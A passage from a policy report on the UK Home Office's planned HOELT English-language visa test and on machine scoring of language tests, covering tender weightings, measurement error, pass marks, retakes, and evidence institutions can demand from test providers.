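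MPs have taken up the security argument. In a Commons debate in June, Blake Stephenson, the MP for Mid Bedfordshire, pointed out that Britain doesn't allow remote-only driving theory tests or school exams (The PIE News, *MPs slam HOELT as debate over international students continues*, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, wrote to the Home Office that month and then questioned senior officials in private. Stephenson (2026), in *Britain should not gamble its borders on at home English tests*, called their answers "far from reassuring", but people who weren't in the session can't judge the answers for themselves.

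The Home Office has replied that every kind of test carries a risk of fraud, including paper and in-person tests. The TOEIC fraud supports this, since impostors sat those tests at supervised centres. The Public Accounts Committee found in *English language tests for overseas students* that the Home Office, which had a weak contract with ETS, had recovered only £1.6 million from the company.

### What the tender requires of the scoring

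Remote testing and machine scoring are separate issues. A person can mark a test taken at home, and PTE's engine scores tests taken at a centre. Almost all the public argument about HOELT has concerned cheating, but a secure test can still give the wrong score.

In the tender notice, the Home Office (2026) asks for a service "underpinned by automation and efficiency" but does not state whether people or software will mark the answers. Scores must map clearly to the CEFR levels from A1 to C2. The notice does not forecast how many people will take the test, and the supplier has to cope with sharp rises and falls in demand. Those conditions favour software, because a company can expand an engine's capacity much faster than it can train examiners. There will be a four-skill version and one that covers only speaking and listening. If an engine marks speaking in the shorter version, its scores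 will account for half of the test.

Test scoring carries little weight in the published criteria for choosing the supplier. Price counts for 40% and quality for 60%, and the Home Office divides the quality share among 20 headings.

| Heading | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Price | 40% |
| Social value (wider benefits to society) | 10% |
| Implementation | 6% |
| The English test itself | 4% |
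| Identity verification | 4% |
| Security | 4% |
| Integrity | 4% |
| Marking and results | 3% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% |
| Other quality headings | 24% |

The Home Office scores each answer from 0 to 10. A bidder that scored 10 for marking instead of 5 would gain 1.5 points out of 100, the same as it would gain by raising its social value score from 5 to 6.5. The weights may understate the importance of marking, because bids also have to reach minimum scores on critical questions, and marking may be one of them. The Home Office releases the detailed requirements and performance targets only to companies that sign a confidentiality agreement.

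The Home Office (2025) was more specific about responsibility in an earlier notice, which told potential suppliers that the winner would mark the tests, monitor how the test performs and secure "independent assurance of test quality and integrity". The supplier would therefore arrange the checks on its own work. This arrangement can still produce honest results, as it did when Duolingo funded the UCL study, but it is much stronger if the supplier can't choose what the assessor looks at or withhold the findings. Neither notice covers those points.

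The winner of the HOELT contract will also need recognition from Ofqual, the exams regulator, according to the Home Office's *English Language* (2026). This gives HOELT a safeguard that a test accepted only by universities may lack. Ofqual can demand information and impose fines, but it learned of the IELTS marking failure only when Cambridge English reported it.

### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. IDP and the British Council, two of the three IELTS partners, run large networks of test centres, which a remote test would make less valuable. Cambridge, the third partner, published the report that recommends keeping the centres. Daniel Isbell, who co-wrote it, has also received research funding from Duolingo and ETS, which makes a simple bias towards IELTS less likely. Duolingo has welcomed the move to remote testing and is an obvious candidate for the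 contract, though no public document confirms that it has bid.

The Home Office also has a financial interest. Test companies currently keep all the fees, and the Home Office told Parliament that the new service would bring a net benefit to the public purse. Some MPs have ties to the industry too. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP who questioned the security of remote testing, represents Cambridge, where one of the owners of IELTS is based.

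These interests are a reason to examine the evidence behind each claim, but not to dismiss the claims. IELTS's warning about remote cheating, for example, is true or false regardless of who makes it. The interests also explain why so much of the evidence compares a company's product with its rival's, and why hardly anyone has paid for research on whether the cheapest reliable arrangement might combine features of both.

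### Where the procurement stands

The Home Office missed its planned date for deciding the HOELT contract. *Who will win the £816 million HOELT contract?* (2026), by the test-preparation company PrepEx, reports that the government told the House of Lords on 25 November that it was still assessing bids, and that no award notice had appeared by the next day. Several leading test providers were still competing in June, according to The PIE News.

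When asked in January whether the Home Office would hold a trial of the remote method, Tapp pointed to its consultations with suppliers, the evaluation of bids and "significant IT testing". In February another Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, promised up to 15 months of operational, security and technical testing before launch. If the testing began in January 2027 and took the full 15 months, it would end in March 2028, which leaves little room for delay if the test is to launch in early 2028.

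Operational, security and technical testing would check whether the system stays online, keeps impostors out and delivers results on time, but not whether a B1 on the new test means the same as a B1 on the tests it replaces, or whether speakers with different accents get the marks they deserve. The 15 months would be long enough to find out by having a few thousand people take both the new test and an existing one, and having trained raters mark their answers. The ministers did not mention such a study in their answers.

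## Setting a pass mark and conditions for acceptance

Any pass mark lets in some applicants whose English is too weak and turns away some whose English is good enough. An institution can choose which of these errors it would rather make, and it can ask the test provider for better evidence about both.

### How measurement error affects the decision

Suppose a university requires an overall TOEFL score of 5.0. ETS rounds the average of the four section bands to the nearest half band, so an average of 4.75 is enough if halfway cases round up. Assume errors follow a bell curve and the published standard error of measurement (SEM) of 0.32 applies to the average before rounding.

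An applicant whose true level (their average over many sittings) is 4.5 then passes only by scoring at least 0.25 above it. That is 0.25 ÷ 0.32 = 0.78 SEMs, which happens about 22% of the time. An applicant whose true level is 5.0 fails about as often, by scoring more than 0.25 below it. The table shows the chance of passing in one sitting.

| True level | Pass mark 4.5 | Pass mark 5.0 | Pass mark 5.5 |
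|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 22% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4.5 | 78% | 22% | 1% |
| 5.0 | 99% | 78% | 22% |
| 5.5 | Over 99% | 99% | 78% |

Raising the mark from 5.0 to 5.5 keeps out nearly everyone at 4.5, but it also turns away 78% of people at 5.0. A university can set a mark between the two by adding up the four section scores itself. A required total of 19.5, for example, would pass about 12% of people at 4.5 and 65% of people at 5.0.

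The 22% depends on the published SEM of 0.32 for the overall score. That is surprisingly large, since luck in one section should partly cancel out luck in another. The section SEMs are 0.37 for Reading, 0.35 for Listening, 0.36 for Writing and 0.22 for Speaking. If errors in the four sections were unrelated, the SEM of their average would be √(0.37² + 0.35² + 0.36² + 0.22²) ÷ 4, or about 0.17, and only about 7% of people at 4.5 would pass. One would expect an SEM of 0.32 if anyone unlucky in one section were equally unlucky in all four. Manna and colleagues explain how they estimated the error in each section but not in the overall score. Their estimates also come from single sittings, which understate the error, so the real share who would pass may lie between 7% and 22%.

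ETS could settle this by reporting how often people who sit the test twice fall on the same side of common pass marks. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional code for test developers, recommends this kind of figure for any test used to classify people. It also recommends reporting the SEM near each pass mark, because precision can vary along the scale. Three American professional associations, for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME), produce the code and last revised it in 2014.

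Even an accurate SEM covers only random error, not an engine's consistent bias against an accent.

### Section minimums, retakes and combined scores

A minimum for each section gives applicants four chances to fail because of measurement error. If errors in the four sections were unrelated, someone whose true level is 5.0 in every section would reach 5.0 in all four only about 38% of the time. With section minimums of 4.5, the same person would pass all four about 94% of the time, while someone whose speaking level was 4.0 would reach 4.5 in Speaking only 13% of the time. Section minimums therefore work better half a band below the overall requirement, where they catch serious weaknesses without failing many people because of measurement error.

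Retakes help both applicants who meet the pass mark and those who fall short of it. With a pass mark of 5.0, allowing three attempts instead of one raises the chance of passing at least once from 78% to 99% for someone whose true level is 5.0, and from 22% to 52% for someone at 4.5. AERA's *Position Statement on High-Stakes Testing* treats several opportunities to pass as a minimum assurance of fairness when tests decide whether pupils move up a grade or graduate. The same reasoning applies to tests that decide who gets a visa or a university place.

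A university can allow retakes and raise the mark to compensate. If it required the four sections to total 20, three attempts would pass about 17% of people at 4.5 and 88% of people at 5.0. Both figures are better than for a single attempt at the ordinary mark. But an applicant at 5.0 who can afford only one sitting would have a 50% chance of passing instead of 78%.

Combining sittings has a larger effect. TOEFL score reports include MyBest scores, which average a person's highest score in each section over the past two years. After three sittings, a person's best score in a section is typically about 0.85 SEMs above their true level. This raises the average of the sections by about 0.28, taking someone at 4.5 to 4.78, which rounds to 5.0. A university that accepts MyBest scores at 5.0 will therefore admit many people at 4.5 who can pay for three sittings. It could require a score from a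 single sitting, or set a higher mark for combined scores.

### Choosing how far to rely on the test

| Choice | Who benefits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the scores | Providers of the tests still accepted | Applicants who can't easily reach or afford another test; the institution, which loses some of them |
| Accept alongside other evidence | Applicants whose scores misrepresent their English | Staff who interview applicants or read extra work; applicants who wait longer |
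| Accept for a trial period and track results | Later applicants, whose institution will know more | The first intakes, some of whom may struggle; staff who collect the data |
| Accept in full | Applicants and admissions staff, who save time and money | Students admitted with weak English and their teachers; applicants the engine underrates, whose cases nobody examines |

Refusing a test sends applicants to another one, which may have its own weaknesses. Refusal makes most sense when applicants can take an alternative with better evidence.

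Professional guidance strongly supports using other evidence alongside test scores. In its guidance on Californian school tests, ETS quotes a standard from the 2014 code under which anyone making a decision with a major impact on a student should consider "not just scores from a single test". Manna and colleagues give TOEFL users the same advice and suggest looking at grades, teachers' recommendations or interviews.

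Extra evidence improves decisions only if it is accurate enough. Suppose a university interviews everyone who scores 4.5 or 5.0 and lets the interview decide. If interviewers are right 80% of the time, people whose true level is 5.0 get in about 84% of the time instead of 78%, and people whose true level is 4.5 get in about 16% of the time instead of 22%. If interviewers are right only 70% of the time, both results are worse than using the score alone. Interviews may help most by catching errors that the SEM leaves out, such as those caused by a memorised answer or an accent the engine handles badly.

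A trial period is useful only if it can show whether to keep accepting the test. Before it starts, the university should decide what to measure, when to end the trial and what result would lead it to reject the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in grades of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the gap at UCL, it would need roughly 175 students with the new test and 175 with an established one. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% would take about 200 in each group. A university that admits 30 people a year with the new test would need about six years to reach 175, so several universities should pool their data.

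Universities could ask all new international students to summarise a recorded lecture in their first week, and have staff mark the summaries without knowing which test each student took. This would give an earlier and more direct answer than grades do. Universities could also admit some applicants who just missed the pass mark and give them English classes, as the University of Hawai'i does. Otherwise they can't tell from a trial who was wrongly rejected.

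Immigration authorities, unlike universities, have no later grades to compare with test scores. An authority could instead offer a random sample of applicants a free second test with a live examiner, and use the result only for research. It has a stronger reason than a university to do this because its decisions are harder to reverse, and AERA, APA and NCME say scores need to be more precise in such cases.

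### What existing rules require of providers

An institution can make its acceptance of a test conditional on evidence. Under the 2014 code, test users are responsible for judging whether scores are trustworthy enough for their purpose, and publishers must give them enough data to do so. The table compares five possible conditions with that code, Ofqual's practice and the commitments Duolingo published in *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025).

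| Condition | 2014 code | Duolingo's commitments | Ofqual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside raters re-mark a sample | Report how consistent raters are; they need not be outsiders | Compare engine scores with human ratings; no outside raters | An assessor must be a person |
| Results by group, with sample sizes | Report precision for each relevant group and describe the sample | Evaluate and document bias; no promise to publish group sizes | Emphasises fairness in its work on AI marking |
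| Notice of engine changes | Evidence applies to one procedure and may not hold after a substantial change | Document why the AI needs changing; no promise to warn institutions | Fined Cambridge English after poorly tested system changes |
| Data access for independent researchers | NCME recognises a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users | Publish research, preferably peer-reviewed; no promise of data access | Can demand information for its own use |
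| A review date | Revise the test if new research or conditions weaken it; no fixed interval | None for acceptance | Has set Cambridge English deadlines for reporting on its repairs |

Duolingo deserves credit for publishing commitments that anyone can check. But Burstein notes that the document isn't legally binding and that Duolingo may change it at any time. The document mentions appeals only against suspicions of cheating. An institution that wants any of the missing guarantees should put them in its own agreement with the company.

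Ofqual's rule on assessors goes furthest, because it defines an assessor as a person who makes judgements about a learner's work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that AI therefore can't be the sole marker. Ofqual (2024) distinguishes AI from computer marking that follows a scheme set by human experts, so marking with an ordinary answer key doesn't count as AI marking.

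The rule covers regulated qualifications in England, but how it applies to English tests is unclear. Ofqual's fine against Pearson implies that Ofqual regulated the online version of PTE Academic, yet Pearson's engine alone marks some speaking tasks in the current test. The supplier of Britain's planned visa test will also need Ofqual's recognition, so the rule could prevent an engine from being that test's only marker. Ofqual updated its AI policy on 16 July 2026, so institutions should check the current version before relying on the rule.

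### Making the conditions specific

Outside re-marking is most useful on a sample of an institution's own applicants who scored within half a band of its pass mark. Two outside raters would mark each answer without seeing the engine's score, and the institution would count how many applicants moved across the pass mark. If about 20% did, a sample of about 250 applicants would estimate that share to within five percentage points. TOEFL has 13 open-ended answers, so this would take 6,500 ratings, or about 325 hours at three minutes each. Universities could share that work. They should also compare the two raters with each other, since some of the changes will come from the raters' own errors.

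Publishing such results is feasible. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports how a scoring engine performed on school tests, on a random sample of answers and on those sent to human scorers because the engine had low confidence. The engine did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that Texas was sending the right ones to human scorers.

A university should ask for results for the first languages its own applicants speak, because a statement about "major first-language groups" may not cover them.

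**Notice of engine changes.** A small change to a scoring engine can substantially change who passes near a pass mark. If an update raised everyone's overall TOEFL score by a tenth of a band, the share of people at 4.5 who passed at 5.0 would rise from 22% to 32%. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* notes that, in simulations, machine scores can become less comparable over time. Before each update, the provider should rescore stored answers with the new engine and tell institutions how many people's bands would change.

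Independent validation must come from people who have enough data and who do not own, sell or compete with the test. Researchers don't need a company's code, because they could submit answers and receive scores, as Perelman did through ETS's practice website. Providers could reasonably object that coaches would use the same access to look for weaknesses, and that answers contain personal data. Vetting researchers and removing names would address most of these concerns. The provider should not be able to veto publication.

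Acceptance could have a review date, lapsing after three years unless the institution renews it, or sooner if the tasks or scoring engine change substantially. Three years is about how long UCL's study took from admission to publication. With a fixed date, someone also has to look at the evidence, which may not happen once a temporary policy has become routine. AERA also says that a joint committee is revising the professional code's chapters on scoring, documentation and the responsibilities of test users.

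A single university has little power to impose these terms on a company with thousands of customers. A group of universities has more, and a government buying a visa test can write the terms into the contract.

### Checklist for an institution

*AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that Pearson's Sarah Hughes said at a Pearson event in November 2026 that people should ask why a test uses AI. The provider should answer the questions below with figures. It should also justify any limit it uses, because ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) advises that no single threshold suits every test.

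| Question | Figure that would answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the engine score as well as a trained person? | Its error and one rater's error against the same averaged human ratings, for each task | One combined figure, or a test on the training answers |
| Is it accurate near our pass mark? | Share of borderline applicants whose result changes when outside raters re-mark them | Only an average for all test-takers |
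| How much does luck matter? | SEM near our mark, from people who took the test twice | One SEM for the whole scale |
| Does the test cover the English we need? | Share of points from tasks like those on our courses | Most points from single words or sentences |
| Do people who pass cope? | Grades and failure rates by entry test, with student numbers | "No significant difference" between very small groups |
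| Is the table of equivalent scores sound? | Number of people who took both current tests, and how closely their scores agree | A study of an earlier version |
| Can people game it? | Gap between engine and human scores on memorised answers | No results from deliberate attempts to fool it |
| Does it treat groups alike? | Engine–human gap for each first language at the same human rating, with sample sizes | "Major groups" only, or no numbers |
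| How often do people correct it? | Share of answers people review, and share of those they change | The provider won't disclose either |
| Would an update change results? | Share of people whose band changes when the new engine rescores old answers | Institutions hear about it afterwards |
| What happens to wrong scores? | Results corrected up and down last year, and the time taken | Corrections only after complaints |
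| Is our pass mark in the right place? | Chance that someone half a band too weak passes under our rules on retakes and combined scores | Nobody has calculated it |
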